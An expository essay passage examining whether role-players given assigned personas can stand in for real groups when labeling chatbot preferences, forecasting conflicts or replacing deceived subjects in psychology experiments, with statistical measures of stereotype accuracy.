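# Can people playing an assigned persona stand in for the real people it describes?

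## What people are asked to do when they are given a persona

Researchers in psychology, economics, survey research and artificial intelligence sometimes ask a participant to act, answer or judge as somebody else. The description they give the participant is an assigned persona, such as a prison guard, a conservative, a blind person, or a named woman with a particular job and childhood. The participant is a role-player, and the real people the persona describes are the target group. Social psychologists were already arguing in the 1970s over whether role-playing could replace experiments that rely on deception. More recently, AI researchers have used role-playing to produce and check data about chatbots.

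In an invented but ordinary case, a company wants to know which chatbot answers suit a retired churchgoer in a small farming town. It hires a crowdworker, someone who does short paid tasks online. She is thirty-one, lives in a city and does not go to church. She reads a few lines about the retiree, then marks which chatbot answer in each of fifty pairs she thinks the retiree would like better. The company files her choices under "rural, religious, over 65". Anyone who opens the file later will think it shows what older religious people in the countryside prefer, though none of them contributed to it.

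Three published studies asked people to judge how well responses suited a persona. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had nine evaluators pick the response that best fitted an invented user and helped that user most, and recorded the majority's choice as the correct answer. In *EMPA*, a test of how well chatbots give emotional support, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had raters study a character's life story and then ask of each reply, "Would I, as this persona, feel understood and supported?" In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a programmer and two answers to a coding request, then judged which answer served that person better. They were told to ignore correctness.

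### Where the answers go

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. They collect many of these choices, called preference labels, and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. Tao and colleagues use a common rule for the fitting, the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that answer *a*₁ beats answer *a*₂ on prompt *x* at σ(*r*(*x*, *a*₁) − *r*(*x*, *a*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The basic formula has no term for who made the choice, so a label from the crowdworker counts as much as one from a churchgoer.

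The usual procedure also treats all users as one person. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) object that training for a single "representative" user may reinforce majority opinions at the expense of everyone else's. Pluralistic alignment means trying to make AI systems serve people with differing values instead of one average user. This requires data on what different people want, and assigned personas look like a cheap source. Some datasets are built from synthetic personas, invented profiles that match no actual person.

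Red-teaming means probing an AI system for harmful or unwanted behavior, before or after its public release. A tester may write to a chatbot as a fifteen-year-old who wants to lose weight fast, or as a chemist with a suspicious order. Ordinary product testing can use personas too. For *Agent-Testing Agent* (2025), ten professional annotators made up a persona with an attitude and a goal, chatted with an AI agent as that persona, and then rated the conversation. In these tests the role-player writes the user's half of a dialogue, whereas the crowdworker in the opening case only judged finished text.

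### Four tasks

"Do this as a retired churchgoer" can mean at least four things, and researchers do not always make clear which one they want.

One task is **acting in a position**, where the role-player takes up a post and does what it calls for, usually facing people in other posts. Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, describes it as involved participation in a scenario, as if one were a teacher, a guard or a prisoner, and distinguishes it from merely predicting how one would behave there. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, a handbook chapter on forecasting, has the forecaster cast people somewhat similar to the real parties and give them their roles before they read a description of the situation, about a page long. The players improvise but stay in role, and the two sides talk until they reach a decision. The forecast is based on how often each decision occurs, so if management's offer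 ends in a strike in four sessions out of five, the forecast is an 80 percent chance of a strike. *Role Thinking* is named for an alternative in which the forecaster skips the acting and only thinks through how the other party sees things.

Even for a simple role, Armstrong allows players to be told either to act as they themselves would in that role or to act as they believe the real person would. Without evidence favoring either instruction, Armstrong recommends running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results differ. Brown, in *Role playing in human evolution*, makes a related distinction in everyday life between people's own personas (an accountant, a mother) and impersonating somebody else. A student who plays a union negotiator and asks what she would settle for is still largely herself, but if she tries to reproduce a particular union leader's temper and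 grudges, she is impersonating him and needs to have known him.

**Answering as a typical member of a group** involves no scenario and usually no partner. The role-player fills in a questionnaire, writes a paragraph or chooses between two replies. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, distinguish in-group answers from out-group imitations, and much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. An in-group answer comes from a member of the target group speaking for themselves, while an out-group imitation comes from a non-member speaking as a member, such as a White participant answering as a Black person. The word "typical" causes a problem because members of a group disagree about most things worth asking. If every role-player gives the answer they think is most common, the group will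 look more united than it is.

**Predicting how a group's answers are distributed** avoids that difficulty because participants don't impersonate anyone. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave crowdworkers survey questions and had them estimate how a group, such as Republicans, would split across the options. In one of their examples, a survey question on whether a person must believe in God to be considered good and moral, 54.8 percent of respondents called belief important and 45.2 percent did not. Someone answering as the typical respondent would only need to say "important", while someone predicting the distribution would also have to account for the other 45 percent. Raters do a similar task when they give a vicarious label, which is a prediction of how another group would label an item, for example whether women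 would find a joke offensive.

The last task is **imagining oneself in another's circumstances**. Psychologists distinguish two exercises here, and *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* describes the psychologist Batson's version of the distinction. In the imagine-self exercise, you imagine what you would think and feel in the other person's situation. In the imagine-other exercise, you imagine what that person thinks and feels, without assuming that they see events as you do. According to *Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone" but for "Being in Someone Else's Shoes"*, people have often confused the two or treated them as equivalent. The confusion matters for data because an imagine-self answer can be sincere and still describe the role-player's own reactions rather than those of the person she is playing. Blindfolding sighted people, a practice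 that Wang and colleagues mention, has a similar limitation, because an afternoon without sight cannot give them years of experience getting about without it.

One pair of answers the crowdworker compares might concern a grandson who wants to live with his girlfriend before marrying. If she answers as a typical churchgoer, she picks the reply in favor of marriage. If she predicts how such people would split between the two replies, she might write 70 to 30. If she imagines herself old and living far from town, she may choose the shorter reply because her eyes would be tired. If the company has her act the part in a conversation with someone playing the grandson, she may give in after ten minutes, as a grandparent might. Each response is reasonable under some version of the instruction, but the data file records them all in the same column.

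Instructions often leave unclear whether participants should imagine being the persona or predict its answers. Castricato and colleagues told their human participants to "put yourself into the mindset of a person with those attributes". On the same page, they asked for the answer such a person would prefer, and ended by stressing that participants should give the response they *think* the persona would give, not their own preferences. The wording moves from immersion to prediction, so a conscientious participant could follow it either way. The wording in *EMPA* ("would I, as this persona") leans toward immersion, while the annotators for *From Feelings to Metrics* judged on the persona's behalf from outside.

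### What the description contains

Besides the task, studies differ in what information the persona includes, and so in what the role-player has to know already.

When the persona is a position, its incentives can be written down. A player who is told each side's goals and history, the options and the stakes can work out much of the rest with ordinary human competence. This is the most favorable case for role-playing, but even here Movahedi doubts that the rules attached to a role in life are the same as the rules for playing it in make-believe. A real guard holds a place in an institution and has to work out how to behave with prisoners, colleagues and superiors who have their own places in it. Movahedi suggests that role-playing might be a good measure of people's attitudes toward those who hold such positions, in which case a mock prison would show what students think guards are like.

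A role-player who is assigned a belief can reason from it. If she is told that the persona considers abortion murder, she can work out an answer on clinic funding without having met anyone who thinks so. But this reasoning soon becomes insufficient, because people who share a belief also share opinions that don't follow from it, and they make exceptions that an outsider would never deduce. To get those right, she needs some familiarity with how believers talk and make choices.

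A role-player can't derive answers from a demographic identity, because no view on immigration follows from being seventy, or Black, or a woman. She has to know how such people tend to answer, from experience or from statistics, and if she knows neither she has only the stereotype. How much this matters depends on the question, as a classification by Wang and colleagues shows. Only women can answer "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" in their own right. Identity is relevant to a question about immigration policy, but people don't need a particular identity to have an answer. Whether a message is toxic is a matter of judgment in which identity may play some part. The lack of knowledge gets worse with distance. Meister and colleagues chose not to have crowdworkers estimate opinion in other countries because, they said, this takes deep local knowledge. Their example shows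 how large the errors could be. In the survey data, 95 percent of respondents in Pakistan called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 6 percent in Japan.

The most detailed personas describe an individual life. The profiles of Castricato and colleagues draw on 33 attributes. One describes a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a retired manager and a Democrat, who is outdoorsy, extremely extraverted and fond of gardening. The example card in *EMPA* is more detailed. Lin Xiaoyue, 23, has quit her job to study for a graduate entrance exam in journalism. Her parents once made her give up art classes, and she gets annoyed when someone tells her it's fine if she doesn't get in. A role-player given this card has less need for group stereotypes because the card supplies motives. She needs something closer to a novelist's skill, and she needs to know the setting, including what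 such an exam means to a family. Because Lin Xiaoyue is fictional, nobody can ask her whether the portrayal is accurate.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

The most obvious reason to give personas to students or crowdworkers is that they are cheap and quick to recruit. Armstrong advises casting people who resemble the real decision-makers if that costs little, and otherwise settling for people who are somewhat similar.

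Some target groups are impossible or too expensive to recruit. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, points out that crowdwork platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk have geographical restrictions, which can make it hard to hire annotators from a particular region or culture. Zhang and colleagues think it is rarely realistic to find raters who match every persona in a large set. In forecasting, a firm that wants to predict how a competitor will respond to a price cut cannot ask the competitor's board to act out its response in advance.

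An older reason for using role-playing is to avoid deceiving participants. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments depended on misleading people into believing that they were giving another person electric shocks. The psychologist Don Mixon restaged the procedure with participants who knew they were acting, and with a paper diagram in place of the shock generator. Movahedi regards the ethical argument for role-playing as the weakest, because a method can be ethical without being able to test a hypothesis. That seems right, since wanting to avoid deception doesn't show that role-playing works.

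Researchers may also want to spare vulnerable people distress. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason to use language models when real participants would face upsetting material, and the same reasoning applies to human stand-ins. Few ethics boards would let a company recruit suicidal teenagers to test how its chatbot treats them. An adult who plays the teenager takes on some of the distress, but has presumably agreed to it.

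These reasons are strongest for the people a role-player is likely to know least about. People who are expensive to find, far away or too fragile to involve are often people the average crowdworker has seldom met.

### The question in testable form

Role-played results could be evidence about the target group or about the players' picture of it. Researchers can treat this as an empirical question by asking whether the target group would have produced the same results if given the same task.

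The real-world data that role-players should be compared with depends on what they were asked to do. If they acted in a position, such as guard or negotiator, the researcher needs to know what real guards or negotiators did in the same situation. If they answered as a typical member of a group, the researcher needs members' own answers to the same questions, and if they predicted how a group's answers would be distributed, a survey of that group. If they imagined themselves in some circumstance, the researcher needs answers from people who live in it. The researcher also needs to define "the same results", because role-players can match a group's average but not its spread, or get the direction of a difference between two groups right but its size wrong.

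Role-players may agree with each other and still be wrong about the people they are playing. Nine city-dwellers may all choose the same reply for the retired churchgoer because they know churchgoers well, or because they picked up the same stereotype from films. To tell which, the company would have to show the fifty pairs to retired churchgoers in farming towns.

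## How to tell an accurate portrayal from a stereotype

If the company shows its fifty pairs of replies to retired churchgoers, it will have two sets of choices to compare, but it will still have to decide what counts as a match.

Players who rely on a stereotype may still portray a group well, if the stereotype is true. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* (Niazi, Inam and Akhtar, 2020) adopts a definition of stereotypes as "beliefs about the attributes of social groups", which leaves open whether the beliefs are true.

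### Direction, size and spread

An accurate portrayal should at least get the direction of a difference between groups right. People can get even this wrong. *Tears or Fears*, which compares beliefs about men's and women's film tastes with their real tastes, cites an earlier study in which university students thought men got better grades than women in a set of "masculine" majors, when women actually got better grades.

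For size, a simple measure is the exaggeration ratio: the difference between two groups as role-players portray it, divided by the real difference. A ratio of 1 is accurate, anything above 1 is exaggeration, and a negative ratio means the players got the direction wrong. The spread ratio does the same job for variety within a group. It divides the standard deviation of the role-played answers by the standard deviation of the target group's own answers. (The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average.)

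Here is an invented example with two groups answering one question on a five-point scale.

| | Real answers | Role-played answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average, group A | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Average, group B | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The players know that B scores higher, but they exaggerate the gap between the groups and understate the variation within them. Their exaggeration ratio is 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, and their spread ratio is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Both errors make the groups overlap less than they really do. If the answers roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen member of B outscores a randomly chosen member of A about 65 percent of the time in the real data and about 96 percent of the time in the role-played data.

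The exaggeration ratio becomes unreliable when the real difference between groups is close to zero. If the groups differ by 0.05 points and the players portray a difference of 0.30, the ratio is 6, although the players are off by only 0.25 points. Researchers should therefore report the raw differences too.

A portrayal can be right about a group's average and wrong about how much its members vary. Heterodox Academy, an association of academics, gives the example of someone who correctly believes that the average man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, but also believes that 90 percent of men are within a thousandth of an inch of that height. The same article argues that everyday stereotypes are about averages and have little to do with variation. That may be true of conversation, but a dataset meant to represent a group has to include its dissenters. Wang and colleagues also treat misportraying a group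 and flattening it as different failures. They test for misportrayal by checking whether a portrayal is closer to outsiders' imitations of the group or to members' own answers, and for flattening by measuring how much the persona's answers vary.

People playing a persona from a group they don't belong to may portray its members as too much alike. *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* compared people's judgments of how much group members differ with the variation in self-ratings from random samples of members. People underestimated how varied the out-group was relative to their own group, and they overestimated how closely out-group members fit the stereotype.

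Even so, the spread ratio can be near 1 without any player knowing how diverse the group is. Players who answer as "the typical member" vary because they disagree about what is typical, and that disagreement can be as wide as the real differences among members. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), people answered as typical partisans, and their answers varied about as much as those of real partisans.

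### Getting one person right

A role-player can also try to reproduce a particular individual's answers. By the 1950s, psychologists were using this task to test empathy. A judge filled in a questionnaire as she thought another person would, and the researchers measured how closely her answers matched that person's. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed with algebra that the score combines several abilities.

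A judge can predict people's answers well because she uses the rating scale at about the same level as most people do, knows which people give high answers in general, or knows which statements most people endorse. Only after removing these three effects can one see whether she knows that this person, unlike others, would endorse this statement. Cronbach called knowledge of the general pattern "stereotype accuracy" and knowledge of how an individual departs from it "differential accuracy". In a small demonstration, eight applicants for interviewing jobs interviewed one another and predicted one another's answers. Their predictions of the general pattern correlated above 0.7 with the actual pattern on average, but they were mostly poor at telling individuals apart. Cronbach acknowledged that a sample of eight can only illustrate the point.

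Judd and Park (1993), in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*, also divided accuracy into components. In *Accuracy*, the psychologist Lee Jussim gives the example of someone who correctly predicts a home run, who may know the batter or may predict home runs for everybody. Jussim finds the components useful but argues that researchers don't always have to separate them, because a simple correlation between judgments and facts already removes many such artifacts.

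For personas, it seems worth separating insight into the people described from knowledge of people in general. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood* points out that a judge can appear to understand someone when she only knows what people are usually like, because most people resemble the average person in most ways. The crowdworker could ignore the persona, choose the replies she likes herself, and still match the churchgoers on every pair where they share her preference. The company would need to know how often that happens before crediting her with insight.

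Suppose a judge's guesses have the right average, a standard deviation *g*, and a correlation *r* with the true values, whose standard deviation is *t*. By Cronbach's algebra, her mean squared error is *g*² + *t*² − 2*rgt*, which for a given *r* is smallest when *g* = *rt*. The most accurate guesses therefore vary less than the true values unless *r* is 1.

Suppose a teacher's estimates of her pupils' IQs have a correlation of 0.40 with their real scores, which have a standard deviation of 16. Her typical error is smallest, at 14.7 points, when her estimates have a standard deviation of only 6.4. If she spreads them as widely as the real scores, her typical error rises to 17.5, worse than the 16 she would get by guessing the average for every child. Cronbach mentions earlier evidence that judges predicted a stranger better by describing the typical person of his group than by describing him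 as an individual.

A role-player cannot always make the best guess about each person and also show how much the group varies. If she makes the best possible guess for each of a thousand retirees, her guesses will vary less than the retirees do, so anyone who uses them to judge the group's diversity will underestimate it.

### Getting a change right

Experimenters usually care more about how an answer changes between conditions than about its level. The company might want to know whether churchgoers trust medical advice more when the chatbot mentions prayer. Role-players could rate all the advice too harshly and still show the right increase. They could also match churchgoers' usual ratings exactly but show an increase that real churchgoers wouldn't, because mentioning prayer is an obvious hint about what the persona is supposed to like.

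*Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit of language models by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), sets out what simulated answers must get right for different purposes. A pilot study needs the direction of an effect, while calculating how many participants to recruit requires its size and the variance. To replace a human sample, the simulated answers must get everything right at once. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and compared the models' answers with the employees' own. The models got the direction of relationships right, but a simulated respondent's answers varied less from question to question than a real one's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19.

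The audit also changed one detail of a profile at a time. Switching the job role moved the role-played answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the 0.46 difference between existing groups of real employees. This doesn't show whether role-play can predict how an employee's answers would change if she were promoted, because nobody in the human survey was promoted as part of the study. To validate role-played reactions to a change, researchers need to compare them with the reactions of real people who went through it.

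### Are stereotypes mostly accurate?

If ordinary people already have a fairly accurate picture of other groups, role-players are more likely to portray those groups accurately. Psychologists disagree about how accurate that picture is, partly because they disagree about what to measure.

Jussim's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* counts more than fifty studies that compared beliefs about groups with facts. For example, a researcher might ask students to estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, then correlate their estimates with census figures. Nearly all the correlations exceed 0.50 when estimates are averaged across a sample, and about half do when each person's estimates are correlated separately. Fewer than 5 percent of effects in social psychology are that large.

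Gender stereotypes, which have been studied especially thoroughly, do not always exaggerate. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*, describes Alice Eagly and Judith Hall's review of 57 studies containing 673 comparisons. People got the direction of the difference right about 85 percent of the time, but they overestimated differences in personality, behavior and social attitudes and underestimated those in occupations, academic performance and cognitive abilities. *Perceived versus meta-analytic effect sizes* (1994) found that people were more likely to be accurate or to underestimate than to exaggerate. When Niazi and colleagues asked 150 women in Pakistan to fill in a moral questionnaire as a typical man, the women underestimated how much men cared about harm and fairness.

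Part of the explanation may be that people learn about groups by watching what their members do. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports that the belief that women are more caring than men is stronger in countries where women are more concentrated in jobs such as teaching. If people form such beliefs by observation, role-players should portray a group's visible habits more accurately than the opinions its members keep to themselves.

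The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that these studies measure statistical beliefs, such as "fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", when they should measure generic ones, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People accept that generic claim although hardly any mosquitoes carry the virus, and they reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. When people hear an unfamiliar generic claim, they tend to assume that it holds for more than 90 percent of the category. In one experiment that Bian and Cimpian cite, people's generic beliefs predicted what they expected of an unfamiliar group member better than their own percentage estimates did.

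Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian offer no data on how many stereotypes are generic, and that a generic belief need not be absolute. Someone can agree that Alaska is cold without expecting frost in Juneau every day. Jussim also objects that they infer inaccuracy from a mental process instead of measuring it. If people had no grasp of the statistics, their estimates would not track the census. But Jussim concedes that political stereotypes generally exaggerate real differences, and that beliefs about national character are often inaccurate when compared with the results of personality questionnaires.

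Jussim has the better evidence on whether people can estimate group statistics. That evidence applies only partly to role-playing, because role-players usually aren't asked for statistics. A player who knows that a group is split may still give the majority's view every time they are asked for the typical answer, and the studies of percentage estimates cannot detect this. Correlations also cannot detect exaggeration, since a person who multiplied every true difference by 2.5 would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

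An exaggerated portrayal can also meet a cutoff for accuracy. Niazi and colleagues use Jussim's scheme, which counts an average within 0.25 standard deviations of the truth as accurate and one within 0.50 as moderately accurate. Jussim calls these limits useful but ultimately arbitrary. In the invented example, the players miss A's average by 0.36 standard deviations and B's by 0.45, so both portrayals count as moderately accurate. Because the errors are in opposite directions, the gap between the groups is off by 0.82 standard deviations, which would count as inaccurate under the same scheme.

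### Why more role-players do not help

A company that distrusts one crowdworker's portrayal may hire a hundred and average their answers. This removes the mistakes peculiar to each role-player, but not the ones they all share.

Write each player's answer as the group's true average, plus a shared error *b*, plus a personal error. The personal errors are independent, average zero, and have standard deviation *s*. Averaging *k* players leaves *b* as it was and reduces the variance of the rest from *s*² to *s*²/*k*. The expected squared error is therefore *b*² + *s*²/*k*, and the expected error, in the root-mean-square sense, is

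√(*b*² + *s*²/*k*).

For group B in the example, *b* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6. One player's answer has an expected error of 0.78. Averaging four players' answers reduces it to 0.58, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.50. Adding another thousand players would make almost no difference. Real members of B have no shared error if they are drawn at random and answer honestly. Their answers vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.1, but the average of five has an expected error of 1.1/√5, or 0.49, which is lower than for any number of role-players.

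The gender research shows that averaging can greatly improve accuracy in practice. In the review that Kara-Yakoubian describes, individuals' estimates had an average correlation of 0.54 with the real differences, compared with 0.77 for the averaged estimates of whole samples. The remaining gap between 0.77 and 1 includes errors the participants shared and any faults in the facts used for comparison.

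Some information about the real group can reduce *b* itself. Cronbach describes an experiment in which judges estimated what proportion of people would pass various test items. After the poorest judges learned the true difficulty of a few items, the average correlation between their estimates and the actual proportions rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

### What agreement between role-players shows

Researchers often defend human judgments by reporting how well the raters agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

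kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two role-players each choose the left-hand reply in half of 100 pairs, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 85, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one answer is very common. If both role-players call 90 percent of messages harmless, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, so 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

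Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement that comes from a shared belief. If two players both assume that churchgoers prefer replies that mention God, their kappa will be 1 on pairs where only one reply does, whether or not churchgoers care. As Bian and Cimpian remark in their dispute with Jussim, "agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy". High agreement does show that the players understood the instructions the same way and applied them consistently, which matters because careless raters would be useless.

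Calculating kappa between role-players and members of the target group, and also among the members, is more informative than calculating it only among the role-players. If churchgoers agree with one another at 0.30 while the people playing them agree with one another at 0.70, the higher figure is a bad sign, because the players show a consensus that the group doesn't have.

### What to compare the role-players with

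All these measures need a benchmark, but "what the target group really thinks" can mean what its members say in public, what they say in private, or how they act. A retired churchgoer might tell her pastor that her grandson should marry before living with his girlfriend. On an anonymous form she might prefer the gentler of two replies, and when the couple move in together she might help with the rent. Someone who plays her as stern would match her public answer but not her private answer or her behavior.

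Whether a stereotype looks accurate can depend on the measure it is compared with. Jussim notes that the national stereotypes that look inaccurate when compared with personality questionnaires often look more accurate when compared with other measures. Something similar may have affected the gender findings. Researchers can check stereotypes about occupations and grades against official records, but for personality and attitudes they depend largely on self-reports, which could account for some of the apparent exaggeration in those areas.

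Group members' own answers can be wrong because people forget, flatter themselves, misread questions, or rate themselves against their neighbors instead of the whole population. The members who reply may also differ from the rest of the group. Graham and colleagues compared role-played answers with four sets of real answers, including answers from a nationally representative sample and from the most extreme partisans, partly because some players might take "typical" to mean someone who follows the party line.

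To find out what members of a group prefer, researchers also have to ask them about their own preferences rather than the group's. *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* explains why women may see themselves differently from women in general, and men from men in general. Similarly, a churchgoer asked what churchgoers prefer may give the same stereotype as the crowdworker.

In a textbook chapter, *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, Funder argues that accuracy is still meaningful without a perfect criterion, and recommends gathering all the available evidence and making the best determination one can. For a forecast of a strike, the best evidence is what the negotiators eventually did. For a chatbot that people use alone at home, private choices between replies are probably better evidence than anything said in front of a congregation.

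The company could also show the churchgoers the same fifty pairs again a month later. Suppose they reverse a fifth of their choices at random, and every pair is equally uncertain. Then even a role-player who knew their preferences perfectly would predict about one choice in nine wrongly.

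## Acted role-play compared with what real people did

Two lines of research have compared what role-players did with what real people did in the same situation. Psychologists compared role-players with laboratory subjects whom an experimenter had deceived. Forecasters had students act out real disputes, such as strikes, and compared the students' decisions with those of the real parties.

### Role-players in place of deceived subjects

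Social psychologists of the 1960s often misled the people they studied. In 1967 Herbert Kelman, a critic of the practice, proposed telling participants what was going on and asking them to act out the situation instead. Greenberg tried this the same year with a classic experiment on affiliation, the wish to be with other people. Freedman objected in 1969 that role-players supply only guesses about how people would behave. If so, role-playing fails for the experiments that teach psychologists the most, in which people do something nobody would have guessed.

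Milgram's obedience experiments are a good test of this objection because people predict the result so badly. In the experiments, 65 percent of subjects continued to the maximum shock of 450 volts. According to Armstrong, Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict this figure, and they put it at 1 percent. When Mixon had 30 people act out the procedure, 80 percent obeyed to the end. The average shock across all 30 was 421 volts, compared with 405 for Milgram's subjects.

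With only 30 players, chance could explain the gap between 80 and 65 percent. Movahedi gives a different count, in which six of Mixon's ten male players obeyed to the end, but that is also close to Milgram's result. Acting evidently came much closer to it than the psychology students' guess of 1 percent. One explanation less favorable to role-play is that players may have heard of Milgram's first results, published in 1963, and known how the scene was supposed to end.

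Even a perfect match would not show why the players obeyed. Movahedi reads Mixon as believing that every social situation has rules, which people discover by taking a role in it. Movahedi asks how Mixon could know that the players were obeying an authority and not just doing what an actor is there to do. Milgram had at least tried to build some real authority into the laboratory, whereas Mixon assumed that authority works the same way in make-believe.

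Armstrong found seven studies that used active role-playing to repeat classic experiments, and judged the results similar in six, which is encouraging, although "similar" is a loose standard. The six include Greenberg's test, Mixon's, and two conformity studies from 1970, by Willis and Willis and by Horowitz and Rothschild, that compared role-playing with deception. The exception was a 1974 study by Holmes and Bennett, whose results differed substantially from the original. Holmes also co-wrote one of the six, a 1975 study of whether role-players can simulate physiological responses as well as self-reports.

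In *Role‐playing as an experimental strategy in social psychology*, Greenwood (1983) argues that researchers were wrong to judge role-play against deception experiments, because the validity of those experiments is also in doubt. Greenwood adds that most of the role-players in these comparisons were not much involved in what they were doing. Greenwood would judge both methods by whether they make the situation real for the participants.

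Movahedi doubts that this would settle much. People in psychodrama, a form of therapy in which patients act out scenes, may scream or cry, but such involvement can have many causes, including some unrelated to the theory under test. Observers are also easy to convince. In a 1968 study that Armstrong cites, they could not tell hypnotized people from people pretending to be hypnotized.

The best-known case of deep involvement is Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. The researchers stopped it early because they feared that a guard might hurt a prisoner. Movahedi and Ali Banuazizi later asked 185 students in the Boston area how students would behave in such a study. About 90 percent expected the guards to be hostile or oppressive, but they disagreed about how the prisoners would act. Banuazizi and Movahedi concluded that Zimbardo's players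 had acted out their stereotypes, especially of guards.

Defenders of the experiment replied that the prisoners rebelled at first and turned passive only after the guards crushed the rebellion. They added that guards seemed to harass prisoners more when out of range of the recording equipment. If so, the players were partly reacting to one another and not just performing for Zimbardo. But guards who start from a stereotype and then react to real provocation may still behave unlike actual prison staff, and the experiment could not rule this out.

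### Answering for oneself and for a typical person

In studies published in 1965 and 1967, the psychologist Daryl Bem showed that guesses can be surprisingly good, although Freedman later assumed they were a poor substitute for behavior. Bem told observers what a subject in an earlier experiment had done and what inducement the subject had received, then asked them to estimate the subject's attitude. The original experiments concerned cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. The observers' estimates reproduced the pattern of results, even though the observers had not experienced any discomfort themselves.

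Jones and colleagues replied in 1968 that the observers, unlike the subjects, did not know what the subjects had thought beforehand. Observers who received more of this information no longer reproduced the results. Bem had meant the method only for inferring internal states such as attitudes, and that same year he conceded that it was not a full substitute for experiments. Matching averages can therefore be misleading, because people can arrive at the right figure as a result of knowing less than the people they are describing, and a fuller description may make their estimates worse.

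*Effectiveness of a Typical-Person Heuristic for the Prediction of Conformity Behavior* (Sakai, 2012) compared guessing about others with playing oneself. It used psychologist Solomon Asch's task, in which people say which of three lines is as long as a standard line. All but one member of the group work for the experimenter and, on certain trials, give the same wrong answer. Sakai had a video of a 1986 Japanese version with 12 such trials, filmed from the seat of the real subject, who answered sixth out of seven.

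Sakai showed the video to 108 students at Sapporo University. Two groups of 48 each first learned the true purpose of the experiment and that the other group members were accomplices. One group then answered as they thought a typical student of their own sex at their university would, and the other as they themselves would if they were there. The remaining 12 students watched and answered without any explanation.

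| | Average wrong answers out of 12 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real subjects under group pressure, 1986 | 4.58 | 4.15 |
| Answering as a typical student | 4.58 | 2.79 |
| Answering as if present oneself | 1.52 | 2.51 |
| Watching without an explanation | 0.75 | 1.48 |

Real subjects who answered alone in 1986 made 0.46 errors on average, so the group added about 4.1 errors. Students who imagined themselves in the room showed only about a quarter of that effect. Students who answered for a typical person matched the real average exactly, but their answers varied less than real behavior did, with a spread of 2.79 compared with 4.15 (a ratio of 0.67).

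Sakai suggests that people can predict behavior when they know the rules and norms of a situation, and that the role-players may not have wanted to look like conformists. The second point seems important because both groups had heard that the experiment was about giving in to a majority, but only the students answering for somebody else could act on that hint without embarrassment. The hint may also have helped them answer correctly, since they could guess that such an experiment was meant to show people giving in.

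The study doesn't refute Mixon, because Sakai's role-players sat in front of a screen and wrote down answers. Movahedi calls this non-active role-playing, and even the advocates of role-playing considered it unsuitable for experiments. The study does show that "what would you do?" can be a worse question than "what would people like you do?" But Sakai's students were describing other students at their own university, so their success doesn't show how well they would have predicted the answers of pensioners or police officers.

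### Acting out real conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts ended. Five of the conflicts were disputes between people who had to deal with each other. Some participants read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list, which Green calls unaided judgment. Game theorists, who study mathematical models of strategic choice, used their expertise to pick from the same list. Other participants, mostly university students, played the people involved until they reached a decision. The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the game theorists' picks and 28 percent for unaided judgment. Picking at random would have matched 27 percent of the time.

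In one of the conflicts, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much lower raise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Green wrote the description, which the principal negotiator considered fair and accurate. Players formed groups of five, with two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. Each player read a role and then the description, put on a badge with the character's name, and introduced themselves in character. The two sides arranged their own meetings. If they had not settled after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, a rule that imitated an employment law that had just taken effect.

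When they finished, the players marked which of three possible decisions matched their own. Groups that ran out of time marked the decision they thought they would have reached. Green counted a forecast as right if it matched what the real nurses and managers had agreed, and 18 of the 22 groups (82 percent) were right. The overall figure of 64 percent is the average of six such percentages, one for each conflict, so every conflict has equal weight even though one supplied 83 of the 158 role-play forecasts.

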